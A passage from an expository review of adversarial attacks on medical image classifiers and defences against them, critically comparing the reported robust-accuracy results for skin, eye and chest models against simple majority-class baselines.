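| AutoAttack | 12.8% | 36.9% | 8.4% | 1.6% |

Adding steps to PGD does not necessarily fix a weak attack. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps when the step size is fixed. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

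Cross-entropy can also fail as the attacker's objective. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 41.16% with a loss that Croce and Hein designed for this problem, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

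DLR = −(z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −1/2. Multiplying every logit by 100 makes the model more confident but leaves the DLR at −1/2, so the added confidence doesn't weaken the attack.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, then FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness, and for 13 of them accuracy was more than ten points below the figure in the original paper. AutoAttack has since become the common test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation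 via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It takes more computing time than PGD. On the Messidor images, Dong and colleagues needed 739 seconds for AutoAttack and 23 for PGD.

AutoAttack cannot be used unchanged on every diagnostic model. The DLR loss needs at least three logits, and the version in AutoAttack needs four, so it works for a model with four retinopathy grades but not for a two-class skin model. Dong and colleagues presumably replaced or dropped this loss for their two-class models.

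No fixed set of attacks covers every defence, so researchers also design adaptive attacks for specific defences. If a model first cleans up its input with a step that has no usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues run that step normally but compute the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. If the model alters its input at random, they average the gradient over many random draws. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly. The standard adversarial training of Madry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on unusable gradients.

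MAAdvT and MPAdvT change only the training, so an attacker has no clean-up step or randomness to work around. An adaptive attack on them would mostly involve trying other losses and rescaling the logits, as Hitaj and colleagues did when they exposed GAIRAT's weakness.

### Gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack:

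- An attack with one gradient step succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed on every image.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Two of these signs appear in the table above, in models without any defence. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 does not make PGD more successful against the skin model, and at 8/255 Square Attack succeeds more often than PGD. Square Attack also beats PGD on the eye model at 1/255, but a sign of masking can result from a weakness in the attack itself, and PGD's settings may explain this one. Dong and colleagues used a step size of 1/255, so at this budget each step moves a pixel value across half its permitted range, which is too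 coarse for a careful search.

A defence can also show none of the five signs and still not be robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that passes the test although its apparent robustness comes mainly from masking. Another check is to plot the loss around an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports a loss surface full of spikes, which became much smoother once the researchers switched off the model's random processing.

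Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking, as it did in the MNIST networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against attacks in three norms. Gradient-free attacks reduced the accuracy of one of these networks to 52%.

An attack with a very large perturbation budget is an easy way to check for both gradient masking and constant predictors. With ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of test images in that class. If a skin model still scores 80% at this budget, either it calls almost every image benign or the attack has failed. An unlimited attack should succeed against any model except one that always gives the same answer, since no perturbation can change that answer.

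### Multi-label tasks, small test sets and the choice of budget

Per-label accuracy can make a severe error on a chest X-ray look moderate. Xu and colleagues show an image with effusion, an enlarged heart and atelectasis (partial lung collapse). The model gave these findings probabilities of 95%, 97% and 73%. After a targeted attack, all three were below 3%, while hernia was at 92% and mass at 98%. If the other nine labels stayed correct, accuracy for this image is still 64% (9/14), although every positive prediction is false. Sensitivity and AUC for each disease are more informative, as is the share of images on which an attacker can make the model miss a true finding.

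Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's goal. PGD on a multi-label model usually raises the total loss over all 14 labels, so the perturbation may mainly affect the labels that are easiest to change. To measure how robust a model's pneumonia findings are, a tester should attack the pneumonia output alone. AutoAttack can't replace this test because it assumes a single correct class.

Small test sets limit how precisely two models can be ranked on any of these measures. The standard error of an accuracy p on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% accuracy on the 379 skin images, it is 2.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Sensitivity is calculated from only 75 melanomas, and a sensitivity of 50% has a standard error of 5.8 points. On the 240 Messidor images that Dong and colleagues kept for testing, a single image changes accuracy by 0.4 points.

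Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than testing them on separate sets. The paired comparison uses only the images that exactly one of the models gets right. With 20 such images among 379, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most √20/379, or 1.2 percentage points, whereas separate test sets of that size would give 2.9. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, and measuring it requires training each model several times.

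ChestX-ray14 is large enough to avoid this problem for common findings, but not for rare ones. A test set of 22,433 images, the number Xu and colleagues used, would contain only about 45 hernias if hernias are spread evenly through the collection. The collection also has an average of 3.6 images per patient, and images of the same patient are not independent.

Robust accuracy at one perturbation budget is a poor guide to robust accuracy at another, and the ranking of training methods can change between budgets. On the two-class eye task, Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was slightly ahead of standard adversarial training at 1/255 but 17 points behind at 8/255. Plotting robust accuracy from a budget of zero to one large enough to defeat any real classifier shows these changes in ranking, and also shows whether the attack works.

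Curl and colleagues argue that attack success rates should be reported with measures of how visible the perturbation is. The argument is sound, since a radiologist may notice one of two equally successful attacks and miss the other. One measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the average squared change grows. It is 36 decibels when every pixel value changes by 4/255, and 18 decibels when every value changes by 32/255. Another is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the structure of the original and perturbed images.

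Their experiment is weaker support for it. They computed attacks on one network and tested them on others, in 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and budget. The success rate had almost no correlation with SSIM, PSNR or ℓ2 size. For transferred attacks on convolutional networks, it stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% while the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. But the networks had been trained on ImageNet photographs and not on medical images, so they probably misclassified most images before any attack. Because Curl and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, one would expect a high, flat success rate. The fooling ratio, or a success rate limited to images the model had classified correctly, would have separated the effect of the attack from the errors the models already made.

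### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Robust accuracy gives no credit for an image if even one permitted perturbation causes an error. Probabilistic robustness measures how often a random perturbation leaves the answer correct. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it for an image x and a largest perturbation γ as

R(x, γ) = E[ 1[h(x + δ) = y] ], with δ random and ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

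If a model classifies a mole correctly under 990 of 1,000 random changes, its estimated robustness is 0.99, while its worst-case score is 0 because some changes cause an error. Zhang and colleagues also describe the measure as the probability that the prediction stays the same, which matches the formula only if the model classifies the clean image correctly. On the 379 skin images, a model that always predicts the most common class would average 80% by the formula and 100% by the description.

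The probabilistic measure is useful because most damaged images in a clinic are not caused by an attack, and a hospital that accepts some remaining risk needs to know how large it is. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images in nine classes. The model classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. High robust accuracy at 4/255 would not have ruled out these weaknesses, because blur can change a pixel by far more than four grey levels.

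These figures depend on the assumed distribution of faults, and an average across faults would depend on how common each one is. A hospital whose scanner rarely produces motion blur would have a much lower error rate than one that sees it every day. Detecting rare errors also requires many samples. If 1,000 random changes cause no error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

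Worst-case robustness needs no such distribution, and it is the right measure when someone stands to gain from a wrong answer. A person who alters an image to support an insurance claim chooses the perturbation deliberately. In the linear model described earlier, an attacker moved the logit almost 400 times as far as random noise of the same size did. That model's probabilistic robustness would be almost 100% even on images that the attacker can always push across the threshold.

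## Results on skin, eye and chest images

Xu and colleagues tested MPAdvT and MAAdvT in 2021 on the three diagnostic models they had attacked. In 2024, Dong and colleagues compared MPAdvT and MART with other kinds of adversarial training, using different networks and stronger attacks. Adversarial training helped a great deal against small perturbations in both studies, but their results differ on how much the newer methods add. In both studies, many of the scores are no higher than a model could get by ignoring the image.

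### The three models before any defence

The skin model, IPMI2019-AttnMel, has attention modules, which are extra layers that learn which parts of an image matter for the diagnosis. It was trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images, on images cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. The eye model, Inception_v3, was also trained for 50 epochs, on images of 299 × 299 pixels. The chest model, CheXNet, started from weights learned on ImageNet photographs, and Xu and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out images.

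They attacked each model with PGD at two strengths and with generated perturbations (GAP) at budgets of 7 and 11, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale. The GAP figures below are for held-out images.

| Images | Skin accuracy | Skin AUC | Eye accuracy | Eye AUC | Chest accuracy | Chest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.5% | 0.744 | 89.0% | 0.971 | 86.5% | 0.807 |
| PGD, 1 step, 2/255 | 10.8% | 0.067 | 19.0% | 0.715 | 64.1% | 0.562 |
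| PGD, 4 steps, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.263 | 45.5% | 0.308 |
| GAP, budget 7 | 30.1% | 0.539 | 29.5% | 0.540 | 58.0% | 0.736 |
| GAP, budget 11 | 21.9% | 0.493 | 23.0% | 0.487 | 39.5% | 0.748 |

A single gradient step at 2/255 made the skin model misclassify nine out of ten images. GAP was less effective against the skin and eye models than four-step PGD, even though its larger budget was almost three times PGD's.

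On skin images, GAP seems to have worked mainly by making the model classify moles as malignant. At a budget of 11, accuracy was 21.9%, close to the 19.8% that a model would score by labelling every mole malignant. The fooling ratio was 80.5%. Accuracy and the fooling ratio add up to 102.4%, about 17 points more than the model's probable clean accuracy of 85.5%. This excess is twice the share of images whose classification GAP changed from wrong to right, so GAP corrected about 32 of the 55 images that the model had originally misclassified. Most of these were probably melanomas that the model had missed.

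An accuracy of 85.5% would equal that of the best entry in the 2016 skin challenge. The model's AUC of 0.744 is lower than the 0.804 that Gutman and colleagues list for that entry, so the model was a respectable but not outstanding classifier without an attack.

The eye model's clean accuracy is harder to explain. *CANet* (2019), which describes a network for grading two eye diseases together, reports 81.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on a two-class version of Messidor. Dong and colleagues reached only 50.0% on the four grades with a ResNet-18 and 63.7% with a much larger network. Xu and colleagues report 89.0% on four grades but do not say how they chose the test images. Every eye percentage in the table above is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test set of 200 images.

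The chest model kept much more of its accuracy under PGD than the other models, but this does not mean it is more robust. Its AUC fell to 0.308, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. PGD may also have changed the X-rays less than the other images because of the normalisation.

### Robust accuracy after adversarial training

For the defended models, Xu and colleagues report accuracy under one attack, four-step PGD at 4/255.

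| Model and images | Skin | Eye | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, unaltered images | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Undefended, attacked images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Standard adversarial training, attacked images | 80.2% | 25.0% | 81.6% |
| MPAdvT, attacked images | 82.4% | 31.1% | 83.9% |
| MAAdvT, attacked images | 82.8% | 34.0% | – |

(The paper gives the attacked chest accuracy as 45.5% in one place and 45.0% in another.)

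Xu and colleagues conclude that both of their methods are more effective than standard adversarial training. The ranking of methods is the same in every column, but the paper does not report clean accuracy, AUC or per-class accuracy for any defended model. Readers therefore cannot tell how much diagnostic performance these models kept on ordinary images, which are nearly all the images a clinic handles.

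#### Skin: 304 benign images out of 379

Standard adversarial training reaches 80.2% accuracy on skin images, the same as a model that calls every image benign. Møllersen, Zortea and colleagues, who took part in the 2016 challenge, confirm in *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection* (2017) that its test set has 75 melanomas, which leaves 304 benign images.

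Despite the match, the model may label some images as melanoma. It would also get 304 images right if it correctly identified 20 melanomas and mislabelled 20 benign images, or 60 of each. But the published accuracy is no evidence that standard adversarial training produced a model that can recognise a melanoma under attack.

MAAdvT's 82.8% is 314 correct images, ten more than the constant answer. To get there, the model must find ten more melanomas than it raises false alarms, which leaves a wide range of possibilities:

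| Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 75 | 0 of 304 | 82.8% | 13% | 100% |
| 38 of 75 | 28 of 304 | 82.8% | 51% | 91% |
| 75 of 75 | 65 of 304 | 82.8% | 100% | 79% |

The first model would be nearly useless for screening and the third would be excellent. MPAdvT's 82.4% corresponds to between 312 and 313 correct images, so it may be an average or a mistake. MPAdvT gets eight or nine more images right than always giving the same answer would, and one or two fewer than MAAdvT. The test set is too small for that last difference to show which method is better.

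An accuracy below 80.2% would not have proved the models bad either. Møllersen and colleagues report that the best challenge system that did not use hand-drawn outlines had a specificity of 0.39 when its threshold was set to find 95% of the melanomas. That gives an accuracy of about 50%, but a dermatologist may well prefer this setting, because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. Møllersen and colleagues also found that systems in the top three by one measure fell to the bottom half by another, so it is a problem that accuracy is the only measure available for the defended skin models.

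#### Eye: all three scores below the largest class

*CANet* reports that 45.5% of the Messidor images are grade 0 (no retinopathy). If the test set has the same mix, a model that always predicts grade 0 would be 45.5% accurate under any attack, more than 11 points above all three defended eye models.

The test set may have a different mix of grades. With 200 images, the 25.0% for standard adversarial training is exactly 50 correct answers. If Xu and colleagues had chosen 50 images of each grade, giving every image the same grade would also score 25.0%. This would be more favourable to MPAdvT and MAAdvT, which would beat that baseline by six and nine points, but standard adversarial training would be no better than the baseline. The size of the test set is not certain either, because the 31.1% for MPAdvT does not correspond to a whole number of images out of 200.

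The eye results are poor on either reading. Xu and colleagues note the large gap remaining between 34.0% and the original 89.0%, and say that resisting more powerful attacks is still difficult.

#### Chest: 95% for finding nothing

The chest model's results depend on how Xu and colleagues counted correct answers when an image has 14 labels, which they do not explain. They probably counted each label as a separate yes-or-no answer. Under PGD at 4/255, the accuracy and fooling ratio add up to 88.7%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 86.5%, as one would expect if both measures were calculated this way.

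If so, a model that marks every finding as absent scores about 95%, which is 11 points higher than MPAdvT under attack and more than eight points higher than the undefended model on clean images. The undefended model has an AUC of 0.807, so it is clearly informative, and its lower accuracy only means that it raises many false alarms. Without an AUC for the defended models, we can't tell whether they are informative too. A model that gives the same answer for every image could score about as well as they do. Each finding that it always marks as present lowers its score by roughly five or six points, so always marking two common findings as present and the rest as absent would give about 84%.

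### Flip probabilities of 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%

Xu and colleagues also tested the MPAdvT models on Robust-Benchmark, their set of images with ordinary changes. The flip probability fell from 9.52% to 0.0% for the skin model, from 12.36% to 0.0% for the eye model and from 38.09% to 0.3% for the chest model. They take this as further evidence of robustness.

A flip rate of 0.0% is almost too good. The example sequences run from frame 0 to frame 20. If each of the 379 skin images has one such sequence for each of the 14 kinds of change, there are 106,120 pairs of neighbouring frames. A rate that rounds to 0.0% allows at most 53 flips among them, compared with about 10,000 for the undefended model. If a model's predictions depend on the evidence in each picture, some moles should score close to its threshold, and rotating or blurring these should change a few of the predictions.

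The simplest explanation for the skin model's results is that it classifies nearly every image as benign. Such a model would rarely change its predictions, and it could still reach 82.4% under attack by correctly flagging eight or nine obvious melanomas. This explanation fits the eye model less well. On a random sample of 200 Messidor images, a model that gave every image the same grade should score around 46%, 13%, 21% or 21%, depending on the grade, and 31.1% is far from all of these. Either the test set has an unusual mix of grades, the model's predictions were much more stable than its accuracy would suggest, or the published figure is wrong.

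The missing counts of correct answers in each class, on clean and attacked images, would show whether the skin model finds melanomas. Xu and colleagues state that their code and trained models are online, so another group could easily make these counts without retraining anything if the defended models are among those released.

### The benchmark by Dong and colleagues

Dong and colleagues filled some of these gaps by reporting clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, testing at four perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and using AutoAttack as well as 20-step PGD. For the eye, they trained on 960 Messidor images and tested on the other 240. For the skin, they used the 2017 ISIC collection of 2,750 images in three classes. They trained each model for 100 epochs, with attacks of up to 8/255.

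The benchmark includes MART, MPAdvT, TRADES and HAT, which adds "helper" images with stronger perturbations to training to protect clean accuracy. It does not include MAAdvT, but on two-class tasks MAAdvT's loss is the same as MART's apart from a constant, so the MART results are a fair substitute there. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack at 8/255.

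| Training | Eye, two classes | Eye, four grades | Skin, two classes | Skin, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.3% / 0.0% | 50.0% / 0.0% | 64.9% / 1.6% | 60.0% / 0.1% |
| Standard | 58.8% / 42.1% | 46.7% / 28.3% | 61.2% / 34.8% | 52.0% / 20.9% |
| TRADES | 62.1% / 25.4% | 44.6% / 12.5% | 62.3% / 18.9% | 52.9% / 12.7% |
| MART | 55.0% / 49.2% | 42.5% / 36.7% | 61.1% / 32.3% | 49.6% / 14.0% |
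| MPAdvT | 59.5% / 42.7% | 47.3% / 29.8% | 61.2% / 35.7% | 52.8% / 22.5% |
| HAT | 62.5% / 20.0% | 46.7% / 1.7% | 68.6% / 22.3% | 57.1% / 12.5% |

MART is the most robust method on eye images, seven to eight points ahead of standard adversarial training, but has the lowest clean accuracy. On skin images at this budget, it falls behind standard training. MPAdvT is ahead of standard training in all four tasks, by at most 1.6 points. On the two-class eye task its lead is 0.6 points, or between one and two images out of 240.

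#### Comparison with the majority classes

On the eye images, always giving the same answer again does as well as most of the trained models. Dong and colleagues do not explain how they reduced the four grades to two classes. The split that *CANet* describes as widely used groups grades 0 and 1, giving 699 images in one class and 501 in the other. With that split, always choosing the larger class would be right 58.3% of the time, with or without an attack. Standard adversarial training has a clean accuracy of 58.8%, or 141 of 240 images, about one more than expected from always choosing the larger class. MART's clean accuracy is below 58.3%, and under AutoAttack at 8/255 every method is at least nine points below that figure.

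Splitting the images into healthy eyes and any retinopathy would lower the accuracy of always giving the same answer to 54.5%. This hardly changes the comparison, since MART's clean accuracy of 55.0% would be about the same. On the four grades, always giving the same answer scores 45.5%, while MPAdvT scores 47.3% on clean images and MART 42.5%.

The skin results look even worse. *An implementation of normal distribution based segmentation and entropy controlled features selection* reports 517 melanomas and 2,233 benign images in the 2017 collection. If Dong and colleagues separated melanomas from everything else, a model that always answered "benign" would score about 81%. Their undefended model scores 64.9% on clean images. They may have split the classes differently or balanced them during training.

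These models are not constant predictors, because their accuracy falls under attack and a constant predictor's would not. Between clean images and AutoAttack at 8/255, the standard eye model loses 40 of its 141 correct answers, while MART loses only 14 of 132. This smaller drop makes MART look robust at large perturbation budgets, and it could mean either that the model has learned more robust features or that it gives the same answer to most images. Sensitivity for each class would distinguish the two, but the benchmark reports only accuracy for these tasks.

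#### Smaller gains than in 2021

The next table compares the advantage over standard adversarial training in the two studies, in percentage points at a test budget of 4/255. The 2021 figures are for four-step PGD and the 2024 figures for AutoAttack.

| Task | MPAdvT, 2021 | MPAdvT, 2024 | MAAdvT, 2021 | MART, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, two classes | +2.2 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| Eye, four grades | +6.1 | +1.2 | +9.0 | +5.4 |

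All four comparisons show a gain in both studies, but each gain is smaller in the later one. The networks, skin images and attacks all differ between the studies, so it is impossible to tell which difference made the gains smaller.

The weaker attack is probably not the whole reason. On everyday photographs, MART lost much of its lead when researchers replaced PGD with AutoAttack. On the medical images, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack give nearly the same results for MART. Both leave 49.2% accuracy on the two-class eye task at 8/255, and on the two-class skin task they leave 34.5% and 32.3%, respectively. HAT is the exception, with 11.3% accuracy under PGD and 1.7% under AutoAttack on the four-grade eye task. No such comparison is available for four-step PGD, the attack that Xu and colleagues used.

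The two studies may also have tested different versions of MPAdvT. The original algorithm leaves half the batches clean, so it should train faster than standard adversarial training. In the benchmark, however, an epoch on the eye images took 54.7 seconds with MPAdvT, 53.5 seconds with standard adversarial training and 16.2 seconds without any attack. This suggests that Dong and colleagues did not leave half the batches clean. The clean batches may well be what helps, in which case their version would miss some of the benefit.

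#### Attackers without the weights

All the figures so far assume an attacker who can compute gradients through the model. Dong and colleagues also built perturbations on a separate network, MobileNetV2, and tested the ResNet-18 on the resulting images. At 8/255, these transferred PGD attacks cut the undefended model's accuracy on the two-class eye task from 71.3% to 10.4%. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 55.8% with standard adversarial training and from 59.5% to 56.1% with MPAdvT. On skin images, both adversarially trained models lost about three points.

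Against this kind of attacker, any of the adversarial training methods prevents a collapse, and the choice between them matters little. An attacker who can query the model many times is more dangerous. Square Attack reduced the model with standard training to 43.8% on the same eye task, nearly as low as AutoAttack did.

### Chest X-rays: the AUC results

For chest X-rays, Dong and colleagues drew 10,000 images from ChestX-ray14, trained a ResNet-18 on 8,000 of them and measured AUC, which a model cannot inflate by giving every image the same prediction. They trained each defence twice, with perturbation limits of 8/255 and 4/255, and tested it against PGD attacks.

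| Test budget | Undefended | Standard, trained at 8/255 | MPAdvT, trained at 8/255 | Standard, trained at 4/255 | MPAdvT, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| 1/255 | 0.233 | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.659 | 0.648 |
| 2/255 | 0.157 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.602 | 0.596 |
| 4/255 | 0.140 | 0.531 | 0.528 | 0.517 | 0.510 |
| 8/255 | 0.117 | 0.355 | 0.349 | 0.304 | 0.296 |

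MPAdvT is slightly worse than standard training in all ten comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.013. Each gap is small enough to come from chance differences between training runs, but the comparisons show no advantage for MPAdvT. Xu and colleagues had found it 2.3 points more accurate than standard training on the same collection.

At the 4/255 budget in the table, all four defended models have an AUC between 0.51 and 0.53 on chest X-rays, so they rank a diseased X-ray above a healthy one hardly more often than chance. Their accuracy could still be high because most labels are negative. The 83.9% accuracy that Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 at the same nominal budget could therefore come from a model that has lost nearly all its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, although their network and attack were different.

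Lowering the training budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised the clean AUC by about 0.02 for both methods but made both less robust at every test budget. Standard adversarial training at 4/255 beat the undefended model on clean images, 0.736 against 0.710. Dong and colleagues suggest that X-rays share so much anatomy that small perturbations act as useful extra training data. The undefended network may also have overfitted its 8,000 images, since its AUC is well below the 0.807 of the CheXNet in the 2021 study. Han and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the clean AUC on their smaller collections, so a gain is not guaranteed.

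### Does a larger network help?

Xu and colleagues attacked several undefended networks on the skin images with four-step PGD at 4/255. ResNet-50 kept 36.2% accuracy, ResNet-101 25.3% and ResNet-152 15.3%, although their clean accuracies were within two points of one another. Xu and colleagues warn against adding layers blindly. VGG19, which has more weights than any of these ResNets but far fewer layers, kept 52.8%, so depth seems to matter more than the number of weights.

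Dong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for adversarially trained networks. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on the four eye grades and three skin classes. MobileNetV2 is the smallest network and Wide-ResNet-28-10 is the largest.

| Training | Eye, MobileNetV2 | Eye, ResNet-18 | Eye, Wide-ResNet | Skin, MobileNetV2 | Skin, ResNet-18 | Skin, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
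| Standard | 24.2% | 28.3% | 41.5% | 23.2% | 20.9% | 31.8% |
| TRADES | 25.0% | 12.5% | 42.8% | 23.7% | 12.7% | 32.3% |
| MART | 26.8% | 36.7% | 40.3% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 33.8% |
| MPAdvT | 27.0% | 29.8% | 43.7% | 25.5% | 22.5% | 34.0% |
| HAT | 27.5% | 1.7% | 43.9% | 27.3% | 12.5% | 34.7% |

The Wide-ResNet is the most robust model in every row. It also has the best clean accuracy, 59.2% on the eye images with MPAdvT, well above the 45.5% from always predicting the same class. But larger models are not always more robust. On the skin images, the smaller MobileNetV2 is more robust than the ResNet-18 with every training method.

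Oddly, HAT comes last on both tasks with ResNet-18, yet first with both the smaller MobileNetV2 and the larger Wide-ResNet. TRADES follows a similar pattern. Dong and colleagues blame the way TRADES and HAT generate their training attacks, but this cannot fully explain the result if the same methods do well on the other two networks. Different training settings are a more likely cause. With MobileNetV2 and the Wide-ResNet, all five methods lie within about four points of each other, so the network matters much more than the choice between MART, MPAdvT and standard training.

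*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested networks of different sizes, with and without adversarial training, on chest X-rays, skin images and OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The smallest network, CBR-LargeT, has five layers. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with the perturbation budget in brackets, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale.

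| Network | Chest, undefended (1) | Skin, undefended (0.1) | OCT, undefended (2) | Chest, defended (10) | Skin, defended (1) | OCT, defended (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% | – | – | – |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 47.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% | 73.0% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
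| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% | 61.1% | 74.9% | 68.0% |

Without a defence, the smallest network is by far the most robust, even though all five classify about 95% to 97% of the clean images correctly. The gap looks this large partly because Rodriguez and colleagues show the perturbation budget at which the networks differ most. The trend for smaller networks to be more robust is weaker among the four ResNets, and on skin images ResNet-50 is more robust than ResNet-20.

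After adversarial training, ResNet-8 is the most robust network on chest and skin images, and ResNet-50 is the most robust on OCT scans. Rodriguez and colleagues propose that the network with the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training will usually be the most robust, and that the smallest network will be the most robust if clean accuracies are similar. Their results only partly fit this rule. On chest X-rays, ResNet-50 has the second-highest clean accuracy, 89.9%, but the lowest robust accuracy.

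Their results suggest how to reconcile the other two studies. An undefended network can use any pattern that lowers its loss, and a large one can learn more of the faint patterns that a small perturbation reverses. Adversarial training stops the network from relying on these patterns and requires it to fit every image together with all its permitted perturbations, which is much harder and may need a larger network. Whether it does depends on how hard the diagnosis already is. On chest X-rays, ResNet-8 still had 94.0% clean accuracy after adversarial training, so it had spare capacity. On OCT scans its accuracy dropped to 78.1%, and the large network did better. The four eye grades and three skin classes of the 2024 benchmark are hard to classify even without an attacker, which would explain why the Wide-ResNet did so well on them.

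Rodriguez and colleagues advise choosing the smallest network that performs adequately, which is sensible for a developer who lacks the resources for adversarial training. With adversarial training, it makes more sense to try several sizes and compare them on clean and attacked images.

### Newer networks and medical vision-language models

The 2021 scores are now mostly of historical interest because they come from older networks and a weak attack, and the 2024 benchmark did not reproduce gains as large. More recent work has moved towards newer kinds of network, usually with standard adversarial training or methods developed for everyday photographs.

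Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, trained five networks on ISIC skin images with standard PGD adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, kept a robust accuracy of about 74%. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, which were designed to run on phones with little computing power, were exceptionally difficult to defend. MobileNetV2 also scored low in the 2024 benchmark. These results support the view that robustness depends on a network's design as well as its size.

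Neethunath and colleagues argue that developers should validate clinical models for robustness as well as accuracy. But the 74% means little without the class mix, since a model that gave every image the most common label would score about 80% on the 2016 images and 81% on the 2017 ones.

Dong and colleagues also tested a radiology version of CLIP, a model that learns from images and text together. They fine-tuned it on attacked chest X-rays from the MIMIC collection, then tested it on other chest X-ray collections without further training. With FARE, the best of three fine-tuning methods, the AUC on ChestX-ray14 was 0.702 on clean images and 0.541 under 20-step PGD. On CheXpert, it was 0.866 and 0.694. The CheXpert results support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the robustness carries over well to new collections, but on ChestX-ray14 the attacked model does only slightly better than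 chance.

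## How attacks and adversarial training change a model's features

Robust accuracy counts only final answers, so it does not show whether a defended skin model still recognises melanomas or calls almost every mole benign. The model's features provide more evidence. A layer's features are the numbers it computes from an image and passes to the next layer. Most layers in an image network produce a stack of grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a patch of dark colour, appears at each position in the image. Near the end, the network condenses these grids into one list of numbers, called the penultimate features, and the last layer uses them to compute the logits.

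### Feature maps, saliency maps and attention maps

Researchers usually inspect features by drawing heat maps, which differ in what they display:

- A feature map is bright where the layer responds strongly to a pattern. A layer can have hundreds of maps, so a picture usually shows one of them or an average, and a bright area need not affect the diagnosis.
- A saliency map shows the gradient of the loss, or of a class's score, with respect to each pixel. It is bright where a tiny change would alter the result most. It does not show which pattern the network responded to, or what a larger change would do.
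- An attention map comes from a module inside the network that multiplies the features at each position by a learned weight. It shows where these weights are largest, but later layers may still make little use of those positions.
- A Grad-CAM map adds up the last feature maps, weighted by how strongly each one affects the score of a chosen class. It is coarse. In a ResNet-50 with 224 × 224 images, the last maps have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

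Xu and colleagues drew feature, saliency and attention maps for a single melanoma image and two attacked versions of it, one made with 40 PGD steps at 5/255 and the other with GAP at a budget of 13. The feature map was bright in the informative regions for the clean image, but bright all over for the attacked ones. The saliency maps also changed, and the strongest attention moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. This happened even though the model's training uses marked regions of interest to steer attention towards the lesion.

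Ma, Niu and colleagues found the same shift in attention when they applied Grad-CAM to medical images (*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, 2019). Attention moved less far in everyday photographs, for example from a cat's ear to its face. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also showed attention shifting on a chest X-ray (*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

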